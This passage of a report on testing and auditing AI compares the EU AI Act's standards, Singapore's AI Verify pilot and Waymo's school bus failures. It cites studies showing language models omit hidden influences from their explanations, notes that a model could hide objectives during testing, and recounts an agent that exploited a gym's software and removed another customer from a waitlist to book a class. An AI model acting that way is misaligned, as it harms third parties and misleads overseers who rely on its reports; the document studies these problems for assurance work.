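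AI inside a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift, follows that product's own assessment procedure, which often involves a notified body. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they apply the relevant standards. When the product contains high-risk AI, they may do this only if they have also applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the requirements in Articles 9 to 15.

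A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a system that conforms to the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Providers may use other methods, but they must then demonstrate compliance themselves. Harmonised standards could therefore supply measures and test methods that are missing from the Act's articles.

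The amended Act also helps with the problem of closed components raised in the robustness catalogue. It requires the provider and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This requirement gives rights to the provider but none directly to an outside auditor.

### Standards and dates in December 2026

The Commission asked two bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By then they had completed one harmonised standard, and the others were still in development.

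The finished standard is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it mainly supports Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. It covers governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, lists 14 October 2026 as the date it takes legal effect. The European consumer organisation ANEC welcomed the standard in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) for turning legal requirements into processes that people can verify. Like the Nimrod audits, though, the standard deals with process rather than the system's own performance.

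Draft standards exist for most of the rest. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists drafts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, datasets, bias and cybersecurity. The human oversight draft was open for public comment until 7 October 2026, according to its German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the usual formal vote on a draft that does well in this public enquiry. Comments from the enquiry will go into the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A critic who finds an untestable clause may therefore have to wait for a second edition to see it fixed. According to a European Ombudsman document, a complainant also questioned how open the process is, asking the Commission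 about the transparency rules for the two bodies and the mix of experts on their AI committee. In November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more transparency (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The EU delayed the rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending regulation of 8 July 2026, partly because the standards were missing.

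| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

As of December 2026, providers do not yet have to comply with Articles 9 to 15, and no harmonised standard covers those articles. If there were still no such standard when the rules take effect, providers of biometric systems and product manufacturers could not use the self-assessment routes that depend on one.

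For systems already in use, a transitional rule matters more than the delay. If a provider lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until the design changes significantly. An auditor may therefore have to determine whether retraining a model counts as a significant design change before checking whether the system complies.

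Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the Omnibus's changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only gained time. She mainly objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but her description also fits the problem of testability, because the Omnibus did not change the wording of the hardest requirements.

### What "correctly interpret" could mean

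Article 14 concerns the people whom a deployer assigns to oversee a system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises what they must be able to do: notice malfunctions, resist over-relying on the system (automation bias), decide not to use its output, override it and stop it. An assessor can check that a stop button works by pressing it, but it is much harder to check that overseers can "correctly interpret" the output, which Article 14 also requires.

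Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that the article sets no threshold for how closely an explanation must match what the model did, and no method for verifying the match. A provider could satisfy a permissive reading with a saliency map, which highlights the pixels or words that supposedly mattered most. The Spanish AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a guide to human oversight, but it is not legally binding and is only a stopgap until the standards are available.

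An explanation is useful to an overseer only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the output, and helps people judge whether the output is right. Researchers have tested explanations against both requirements.

#### Are explanations faithful?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple test of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's output. The test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change a great deal. Maps from some methods did, but those from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method, still looked much the same after the upper layers were randomized. They mostly traced the edges of objects, which a viewer could easily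 mistake for the model's reasoning. An assessor with white-box access can repeat this test on any network.

Language models' explanations of their answers may leave out what influenced those answers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions after a set of worked examples. In one version, they reordered the answer options in the examples so that the correct one was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. This and another kind of bias lowered accuracy across 13 reasoning tasks by as much as 36%. The models gave plausible reasons for their wrong answers, and only one of the 426 explanations the researchers reviewed mentioned the bias.

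In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option, and looked at the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Explanations that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation is not necessarily more complete.

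All these models are out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The method still works, and an auditor who can read the explanation needs only black-box access to use it. It can show that explanations omit a particular influence, but not that they include every influence, because the tester has to think of each one first.

#### Do explanations help people catch errors?

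Even a completely faithful explanation may not help. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. Some saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw exactly how it calculated them. Seeing a simple model's workings helped participants predict its output. But seeing the workings made people worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, for example on an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

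A medical experiment comes closer to the oversight that Article 14 describes. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians in the United States to read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some cases came with predictions from an ordinary AI model, and others with predictions from a deliberately biased one, such as a model that favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray each prediction was based on.

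| What the clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy compared with no AI (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no explanation | 2.9 points higher |
| Ordinary model, with explanation | 4.4 points higher |
| Biased model, no explanation | 11.3 points lower |
| Biased model, with explanation | 9.1 points lower |

The heat maps for the biased models highlighted areas unrelated to the diagnosis, so the clinicians had a visible clue that something was wrong. Showing them the heat maps made a difference of only about two points, which could easily be chance. A provider could truthfully report that these explanations revealed the bias, even though the overseers would still have missed most of its effects.

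Explanations do help in some conditions. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with an AI that sometimes suggested the wrong exit. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the suggestion easy to check, people followed fewer wrong suggestions. This would explain why the heat maps helped so little, since checking one against an X-ray takes nearly as much skill as making the diagnosis.

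#### A test of interpretation

An assessor could directly test the people overseeing a system. For a CV-sorting tool, a checkable claim might be that recruiters who see version 3.2's explanations reject at least 80% of its wrong recommendations. The assessor would mix recommendations known to be wrong into a set of real applications and compare these recruiters with a second group who see no explanations. The test should also count how many correct recommendations the recruiters reject, because they could catch every error by rejecting everything.

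Suppose the recruiters catch 170 of 200 errors, or 85%. Treated as 200 independent trials, this gives a 95% interval from just over 80% to about 90%, which supports the claim. But if 20 recruiters judged ten errors each, the trials are not independent, because a careless recruiter will miss several. The usual correction divides the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of judgements per person and ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same person. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the 200 judgements are worth only about 105. The interval widens to about 78% to 92%, and the test no longer supports the claim. The assessor needs more recruiters, and more judgements from the same 20 would help much less.

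Such a test probably makes the system look better than it is, because people look harder for errors when they know they are taking part in a test. Records of how often recruiters override the system in daily use would help show how large this effect is.

### Turning the Act into benchmarks

An assessor could try to cover the whole Act with standard tests instead of testing one requirement in depth. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) attempted this for language models in *COMPL-AI Framework*. The team, from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, derived technical requirements from the Act and linked twelve of them to 27 benchmarks. They then ran the benchmarks on twelve models and scored the results from 0 to 1.

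The models did worst on robustness, safety, diversity and fairness. On a measure of discriminatory output, for example, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.46 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5 72B Chat scored 0.37. On resistance to prompts designed to hijack the model, Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat scored 0.42. Claude 3 Opus had the highest average, 0.89. These results are out of date because companies have since replaced all of these models.

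The findings about gaps in the framework are less outdated. The team found no suitable benchmark for explainability or for corrigibility, meaning how readily people can correct or stop a system. Both are very important for Article 14. The benchmarks for interpretability, a related category, measured whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy. This helps an overseer focus on uncertain answers, but it doesn't explain any of them. The available tests for privacy and copyright were also too narrow to support many conclusions.

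The scores also have no legal meaning, since the Act sets no threshold that would make 0.46 a fail or 0.89 a pass. Articles 9 to 15 apply to whole systems, whereas the benchmarks test only the model. The team's reading of the Act also predates the Omnibus, the first harmonised standard and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

General-purpose models have separate rules. Article 55 applies to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate these models, including with simulated attacks, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Code of Practice (2025), which companies may sign to show how they comply, adds evaluation by qualified independent evaluators. A company can go without these evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to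 be safe, or if it has searched for evaluators and found none. The code also requires signatories to assign four internal responsibilities for risk, including one for assurance, as DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out. Only harmonised standards, not the code, can give companies a presumption of conformity, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for these models.

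### Should the requirements be more precise?

Lawyers call wording such as "appropriate level" and "correctly interpret" open-textured because its meaning depends on the case. This suits a law with such a wide scope. The same article has to work for exam scoring and surgical robots, and catching 80% of errors might be enough for exam scoring but disastrous for surgery. Open wording also outlasts particular methods. If a law in early 2018 had named Guided Backpropagation as an acceptable explanation method, it would have endorsed a method that failed a basic test later that year. Verma and colleagues see another benefit in not prescribing a technique, which is that it leaves room to develop and validate better ones.

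Critics complain that nobody can test such a requirement as written. Two competent assessors may read it differently, and a provider can choose the reading that its system already satisfies. An authority that suspects a breach then has no agreed measure for showing it.

The complaint about vague requirements applies more strongly to the AI Act than to open wording in general. British nuclear operators also work to broad goals, but they have to persuade an inspector that they have met them. Most providers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance, so a sceptical outsider may never check how they interpreted a vague requirement.

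More precision does not require the same number for every system. Article 9 already requires testing to ensure compliance with the whole group of requirements, including Article 14, and requires providers to set their thresholds beforehand. Arguably, then, the provider of a CV sorter must already state what share of errors its overseers should catch. The standard on human oversight could make this explicit and specify how to run the trial, while leaving the figure to the provider. An assessor could then check the result and challenge the figure if it was too low.

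## Singapore's AI Verify and its pilot with deployed systems

Singapore publishes test methods for AI under a voluntary scheme that lets each company set its own thresholds. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Singapore's data protection regulator launched the scheme, AI Verify, in May 2022 as a testing framework with accompanying software. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, now runs it. In 2025 the foundation and IMDA arranged for outside specialists to test 17 generative AI applications, nearly all of which already had users.

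### From principles to checks

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* divides each of its eleven principles into outcomes a company should achieve, processes for achieving them, and evidence that the company has carried out those processes. The current version, from May 2025, extended the framework to generative AI and contains 106 checks, while version 2.0 of the software tracks 85. The software can also run technical tests, but the foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* lists these for only three principles, the same three as in the first version.

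| Principle | Process checks | Technical test |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 15 | No |
| Explainability | 1 | Yes |
| Reproducibility | 10 | No |
| Safety | 17 | No |
| Security | 14 | No |
| Robustness | 10 | Yes |
| Fairness | 6 | Yes |
| Data governance | 4 | No |
| Accountability | 14 | No |
| Human agency and oversight | 9 | No |
| Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | 6 | No |

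In a process check for transparency, one outcome is that the company informs users and other affected people about the system's purpose, limitations and risks. The company can work towards this by writing an internal policy on communicating with consumers, with the policy document as evidence. It records what it has done, and the software adds this to a summary report. An auditor can confirm in minutes that the policy exists. But a company that ignored its policy would still pass this check, so the auditor also has to look at what customers see.

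One of the fairness outcomes is that the company tests for potential bias. The tester loads the model file and a dataset into the software, which compares the model's results across groups. Suppose a loan model approves 300 of 500 men and 240 of 500 women. The approval rates are 60% and 48%, and the ratio between them is 0.8. The report can show these figures in a bar chart, and a second auditor with the same file and data should get the same figures. The choice of metric is still open to dispute. If fewer women than men in the dataset would have repaid their loans, the model might approve the same share of applicants who would have repaid in both groups, and a metric based on that share would show no gap.

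These tests use only the model's outputs, but the software needs the model file to run them, so an outside tester depends on the company's cooperation. They also work only on image and tabular data models. The foundation offers a separate tool, Project Moonshot, for applications built on language models.

### What a completed report leaves out

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* describes itself as an overview of how a model performs against the framework, and does not say whether the model passed. In its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, IMDA (2026) rejects a universal baseline because a medical diagnosis application needs to be more accurate than one that answers customer enquiries, so each organisation has to set its own threshold. Moonshot grades individual tests from A to E, as AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based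 App Testing* shows, but the organisation still has to decide which grade is good enough for its application.

The report also contains no overall argument that the system is safe. According to AI Verify Foundation's *How it works*, a pie chart can summarise how far a system meets the safety criteria. The chart would look nearly complete for a system that met 16 of 17 criteria, even if the unmet one was regular testing for possible harms. To build a safety case from the report, a company would have to name the hazards of its particular use, explain why these checks cover them, and set a limit for each measure.

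The AI Verify Foundation recognises a report only if the software generated it and nobody has modified it. This rule guards against edited results, but a company can still choose a dataset that makes its system look good.

### The 2025 pilot

The Global AI Assurance Pilot ran from February to May 2025 and covered technical testing but not process compliance. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), it matched 17 organisations that had built or deployed applications with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of these 33 organisations were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places. Testers had to examine the whole application, not just the language model. Nine applications were in full production, seven were in beta or open to selected users, and one was still in testing. Most served employees, and 12 of the 17 involved a person in each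 use.

Each organisation first chose the risks that mattered most to it. Inaccurate or incomplete output was the most common, followed by breaches of industry rules and unsafe content. The testers then had to find measures for these risks, such as those below.

| Application | Risk | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of job candidates | Unfair bias | Ratios between groups' results, by sex, by race and by both together |
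| Draft emails to a bank's wealthy clients | Inconsistent output | Similarity of drafts generated from the same inputs |
| Changi Airport's chatbot | Refusing legitimate questions | Share of refused requests that it should have answered |
| Anti-money-laundering assistant | Inaccuracy | Whether names, dates and amounts are present and correct |

"Faithfulness" is a standard measure, but it can mean either that the source supports everything in an answer or only that the source does not contradict it. Suppose a bank's handbook says that branches open on weekdays, and a chatbot answers that they open on weekdays at nine. The answer fails under the first definition but passes under the second. An auditor who sees a faithfulness score of 95% needs to know which definition the tester used.

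Realistic test data was the hardest thing to find, and 13 of the 17 pairs reported difficulty. Few had enough historical records, and privacy rules restricted the use of some of those, so many testers created their own data. For a road safety chatbot, the tester had a language model write questions from the document the chatbot draws on. This quickly produces a large test, but the document probably answers most of the questions, and real drivers may ask about things it doesn't cover.

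Time was short, and most testers ran only a few hundred test cases. By the 3/n rule, 300 independent cases without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Catching a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts. In a guest article in the pilot report, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI wrongly puts the number at about 10,000. With that many prompts, the chance of seeing even one such failure is about 63%.

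### Colonoscopy summaries at Changi General Hospital

Changi General Hospital, a public hospital in Singapore, built an application that reads colonoscopy and tissue reports and recommends when each patient should return. A fine-tuned version of Anthropic's Claude extracts eight key facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and applies guidelines from a US medical task force. The hospital wanted to use the application widely without a person checking every summary. It had been scoring the summaries with an off-the-shelf metric and wanted to know whether that metric was reliable.

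The tester was SoftServe, a consulting company. As AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) explains, it used about 100 anonymised past reports for which medical experts had supplied the correct facts and recommendations. Its scripts then made four comparisons:

1. The eight extracted facts against the experts' facts.
2. The recommendation against the experts' recommendation.
3. The facts against each other. If the application found no adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer), for example, it should not report a size for the largest one.
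4. The recommendation against the guidelines, which SoftServe had rewritten as rules in code.

The numerical results are confidential, but SoftServe disclosed that the recommendation was sometimes right even though a fact was wrong. Suppose a patient has six adenomas, the largest 12 millimetres across, and the application reads this as 8. Under the US guidelines, six adenomas are enough to call for another colonoscopy in three years, so the recommendation is still right, and a test of the final output alone would count the case as a success. If the patient had only one adenoma, the same mistake could lead the application to recommend waiting seven years or more instead of three.

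SoftServe could find such errors because the application reported its intermediate facts, though the hospital had to alter the prompt to get them in a structured format. The tested version therefore differed slightly from the original, and an auditor would want to know whether the change affected accuracy. In four of the pilot's applications, testers had trouble tracing the steps between input and output.

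The test also had faults, since SoftServe's coded rules missed some edge cases. The sample of 100 reports was too small for the hospital's purpose. Even if every recommendation had been right, the true error rate could have been as high as 3%. SoftServe acknowledged that clinical reports vary more than a sample of that size can capture.

### Language models as judges

SoftServe could score its results with ordinary code because it was comparing structured facts. Code is much less useful for judging whether a free-text answer is polite or complete, and human experts are slow and expensive. Most of the pilot's testers therefore had a language model grade at least some outputs, usually with people checking a sample of the grades. Leigh Bates of PwC, another testing firm, warns in the pilot report that a model used this way depends heavily on its prompt and that its reasoning is hard to audit.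 It may also give higher grades to outputs from its own family of models, though PwC had not seen this in its assessments.

A judge's mistakes also bias the overall score, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Let θ be the true share of good answers, q₁ the chance that the judge accepts a good answer, and q₀ the chance that it rejects a bad one. The judge accepts a share q₁ of the good answers and wrongly accepts a share 1 − q₀ of the bad ones, so the expected score is

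p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, an application that answers 90% of questions well gets an expected score of 84%. One that answers only 50% well gets 60%. The judge makes the good application look worse and the bad one look better. Solving the equation for θ corrects the bias:

θ = (p − (1 − q₀)) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For a score of 84%, this gives (0.84 − 0.3)/0.6, or 90%.

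The correction makes the result less precise. With 300 graded answers, a score of 84% has a margin of about 4 points, and dividing by 0.6 widens this to about 7. The tester must also estimate q₁ and q₀ by comparing the judge's grades with human ones. If the estimates are based on 100 good answers and 100 bad ones labelled by people, their uncertainty lowers the bottom of the 95% interval for θ from about 83% to about 79%. An auditor should ask for the human labels as well as the judge's score, and check that the labelled answers come from questions similar to those in the test.

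Adding more judges may not help much. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, reports a study in which 14 language models judged feedback on faulty Python programs. A majority vote reduced the largest error only from 17.6% to 14.8%. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges objected reduced it to 2.8%, which suggests that the judges mostly erred by accepting bad feedback. A statistical correction based on about 200 hours of human annotation reduced it the most, to 1.2%.

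### After the pilot

The AI Verify Foundation turned the pilot into a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. Its *Case Study Compendium* lists 13 new cases for 2026, including agents for hiring and accounting. The foundation says that taking part brings no regulatory approval. Neither IMDA nor any other regulator sees the test results unless a participant asks to share them, and the published case studies omit them. Outsiders can therefore learn how a tester examined an application, but usually not how well the application performed.

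In January 2026 IMDA published the first full version of its starter kit, which covers five risks: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and adversarial prompts. A second kit, for AI agents, followed in October. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, reports that the second kit checks which tools an agent used, what information it accessed and whether it kept to its permissions. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave the example of an agent assigned to book a gym class. To get a place, it exploited a flaw in the gym's software and removed another customer from the waiting list. A test that checked only for a successful booking could have missed this.

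The foundation has also begun to accredit testing firms. The first five all took part in the 2025 pilot. According to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026), accreditation lasts one year and covers only specific kinds of testing. Accreditation concerns the firm's competence, and AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation* warns that it does not guarantee the safety of the systems the firm tests. The client may still choose which risks an accredited firm tests for and set the thresholds.

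Two accredited firms could also test the same application differently. Singapore has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red-teaming for generative AI. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* presents the standard as a way to make test results easier to reproduce and compare.

### How much can outputs settle?

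Seth and Sankarapu compared 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, including the EU AI Act, and called AI Verify the strongest positive example. They judged it the only one in which outsiders could routinely verify some of the claims, because it breaks principles into narrow claims that a tester can settle from outputs.

Seth and Sankarapu are right about the technical tests. The loan model's approval ratio is a definite number that a second tester can check, while Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires only an "appropriate level" of accuracy. But their description fits less of AI Verify than their rating suggests. They count questionnaire answers, along with test results, as evidence that others can reproduce with black-box access, yet querying a model cannot show whether its maker has a communication policy or has assigned responsibility for failures. The eight principles without a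 technical test account for 89 of the 106 checks, and IMDA calls the framework a process checklist. The pilot's tests are closer to what Seth and Sankarapu describe, but their results are unpublished, so outsiders cannot compare them with their own.

Seth and Sankarapu also name claims that AI Verify does not settle: that a model has no hidden objectives, is not prone to deceive, and keeps stable goals over long tasks. Examining outputs cannot establish the first, because a model that hides an objective during testing can behave just like one that has none. The new kit for agents helps a little with long tasks, since an auditor can follow the logs step by step to see where an agent departed from its instructions. But the logs cover only the tasks that someone ran, and an agent that stays within its permissions for an hour may still exceed them over a week.

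## Waymo's audited safety case and the school bus failures

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has published its method for building a safety case and hired an outside auditor to examine how it applies that method. In November 2025, Waymo announced that it had passed the audit. That month it was also replacing software that had made its cars drive past stopped school buses, and the violations continued after the replacement. Waymo's recall report and several federal documents are public, so anyone can compare what the auditor examined with what the cars did.

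### How Waymo builds its safety case

The main American standard for safety cases in this field is UL 4600, which covers autonomous products. According to *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), the standard lists the minimum topics to consider but leaves each company to decide how to structure its argument. The paper explains how Waymo structures its own.

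Waymo's top claim is that its driverless ride service presents no unreasonable risk, which is also what US law requires of vehicles on public roads. ISO 26262, a standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, defines a risk as unreasonable if society's moral norms make it unacceptable in its context. Nobody can measure that directly, so Waymo breaks the claim down by type of hazard and sets acceptance criteria for each. The claim covers the whole service, including the remote staff who advise the cars.

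Waymo sorts hazards into three groups. Architectural hazards, such as a blind spot between sensors, come from the vehicle's design. Behavioural hazards, such as passing too close to other road users, come from how it drives. In-service operational hazards, such as a malicious person getting into a car, come from running a fleet. For behavioural hazards, Favarò and colleagues list five attributes that the acceptance criteria must together cover. The last column of the table applies these attributes to a car that passes a stopped school bus.

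| Attribute | Range | Passing a stopped school bus |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | From minor to fatal injury | Potentially fatal |
| Role in the conflict | The car starts the conflict, or responds to one | The car starts it |
| Capability | Obeying the law, avoiding conflicts, avoiding collisions | Obeying the law, first of all |
| Condition of the system | Normal or degraded | Normal, since no part has to fail |
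| Level of judgement | Single events, or rates over many events | Either |

The second row shows why one good test result isn't enough. In this test, Waymo's software must avoid collisions at least as well as NIEON, a computer model of an attentive driver, in every group of scenarios and road users. The test covers only conflicts that someone else starts, such as another driver pulling out suddenly, so even a perfect score wouldn't be evidence that the car waits for a school bus.

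For each acceptance criterion, the safety case claims that the criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the service meets it. Waymo writes the arguments in plain language in a table instead of drawing them in GSN. The table has columns for evidence, limitations, and rejected alternatives. Favarò and colleagues added the last two columns to counter confirmation bias, a danger that Haddon-Cave also saw in GSN charts.

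Waymo then carries out what it calls a case credibility assessment, which has three parts:

- **The argument.** Reviewers ask whether each acceptance criterion is reasonable, and whether all of them together are enough to support the top claim.
- **The evidence.** Reviewers ask how rigorous each test was, and whether the tests cover the conditions that matter.
- **The implementation.** Reviewers ask whether staff follow the procedures and keep the safety case up to date.

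Waymo's safety case is written by safety experts who did not develop the test methods. The people who run those methods check it for accuracy, and a separate reviewer looks for bias. All of them work for Waymo, so the arrangement is independent only within the company.

The paper describes a method but does not include the safety case itself. Readers can learn that Waymo's criteria have to cover traffic law, but not whether Waymo set a limit for passing school buses or what that limit was. Favarò and colleagues also acknowledge that "well-made arguments do not imply a good ADS" (automated driving system).

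### Comparing crash rates with human drivers

Waymo draws on simulation, staged tests and records from the road. The road records are the most persuasive to outsiders because they concern real harm. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* quotes a December 2025 statement by Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, that Waymo has about 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, which would be a reduction of about 92%. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, said the fleet had driven over 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding roughly two million more each week.

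Peña's figure needs a margin of error because crashes of this kind are rare. Suppose human drivers would have had 60 such crashes over the same distance and Waymo had five. The usual 95% interval for a count of five runs from about 1.6 to 11.7, so the true ratio could be from about 5 to 37. Even a ratio of 5 would be a large improvement, but "12 times" would be much less precise than it sounds.

An auditor would also ask which human drivers Waymo used for comparison. A fair benchmark uses drivers on the same kinds of roads in the same cities, and counts minor injuries the same way for them as for Waymo's cars. People often don't report small crashes to the police, which makes human drivers look safer than they are unless the analyst corrects for the unreported crashes.

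A more basic limit is that a crash rate combines every situation and every software version into one number. A new release can introduce a fault in one rare situation without noticeably changing that number. Favarò and colleagues warn that aggregate measures can hide poor performance in particular scenarios, and they recommend combining them with criteria for single events. The school bus failures, for example, caused no crashes and so did not affect the crash rate.

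### What TÜV SÜD audited

TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, spent several months on two audits of Waymo, one of how it manages its safety case and one of its remote assistance programme. Waymo describes both in its announcement.

For the safety case, the auditors reviewed policy documents on how staff create claims, identify evidence and manage the process. They also checked whether staff applied the policies consistently, partly by interviewing Waymo employees. They concluded that the programme followed all the guidance in an Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) best practice on safety case assessment, and that it met ISO 15026-2, which specifies what an assurance case must record.

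The auditors reviewed training and working practices for remote assistance and spent several days on site watching operations. They concluded that these followed the AVSC best practice on the uses of remote assistance. Waymo's remote agents do not steer the cars. The software can send an agent a question when it is uncertain about a situation, but Waymo says the software stays in control and does not rely solely on the answer.

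This was mainly process evidence. Waymo's announcement doesn't mention any driving tests, independent analysis of crash data or attempt to recheck the result behind a particular claim. Bijoy Bhaskaran of TÜV SÜD accurately described the purpose as demonstrating "procedural rigor and implementation evidence". But the announcement also makes broader statements, such as that the audit verified "over a decade of engineering rigor", and readers could easily take these to mean more than that.

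### The first school bus failures

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign from its side. Texas law requires drivers to stop and wait until the signals end. On a road without a divider, this also applies to oncoming drivers.

NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Georgia drove around a stopped school bus. The car passed close to students getting off and then continued along the whole left side of the bus, past its extended stop arm. NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before, given how far the fleet drove each week.

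Waymo found a cause that month and described it in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which it reported the recall. The software already included a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a car waiting at a school bus could calculate that it was in the way and set off again to clear the path. Neither part was obviously faulty by itself, since the feature had caused no known trouble before and the new predictions were meant to be an improvement.

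The same report includes a chronology:

- **22 September:** the first known failure. A car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on too early.
- **30 October:** a Waymo safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule.
- **5 to 17 November:** Waymo installed the fix on all affected cars.
- **10 December:** Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. Because it had already updated their software, no car had to go to a garage.

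Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, and to no collisions. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email NHTSA sent to Waymo on 24 November, refers to 19 incidents that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented. Some of these may have had a different cause or not led to a citation. In one of them, according to The Robot Report, a car drove past moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

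The district wrote that five of the 19 incidents happened after Waymo had assured it that software updates would solve the problem. That alone does not show the fix failed, because Waymo took 12 days to install it and some of the cars may still have had the old version. An auditor would settle the question by matching each incident to the software the car was running at the time. The school district does not have these records, but Waymo does, since it owns every car.

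The district also asked Waymo to stop driving near schools when children were arriving or leaving. Waymo refused, and told Axios that the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

### The remote agent's "No"

An incident occurred on 12 January 2026, almost two months after the fix. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives a preliminary account. The NTSB investigates accidents and makes recommendations but does not regulate.

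Shortly before eight in the morning, a school bus stopped on a street in Austin to pick up students, with its lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed in the meantime. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. The vehicle behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, including the Waymo car, and nobody was hit.

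In this incident the car waited until a person gave it a wrong answer, whereas in the failure described in the recall report, the car left because its software calculated that it was blocking the bus. The fix could therefore have worked exactly as Waymo described and still not have prevented this incident. Waymo's assurance that the software does not rely solely on its agents also looks weaker, because nothing else the car detected was enough to keep it from driving off.

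A safety case can treat the agent as a second layer of protection and estimate how often both layers fail. Suppose the software is unsure about one active school bus in 50 and asks an agent, who wrongly answers "No" one time in 200. If the software always accepts the answer, the chance of an illegal pass at any given bus is

1/50 × 1/200 = 1/10,000

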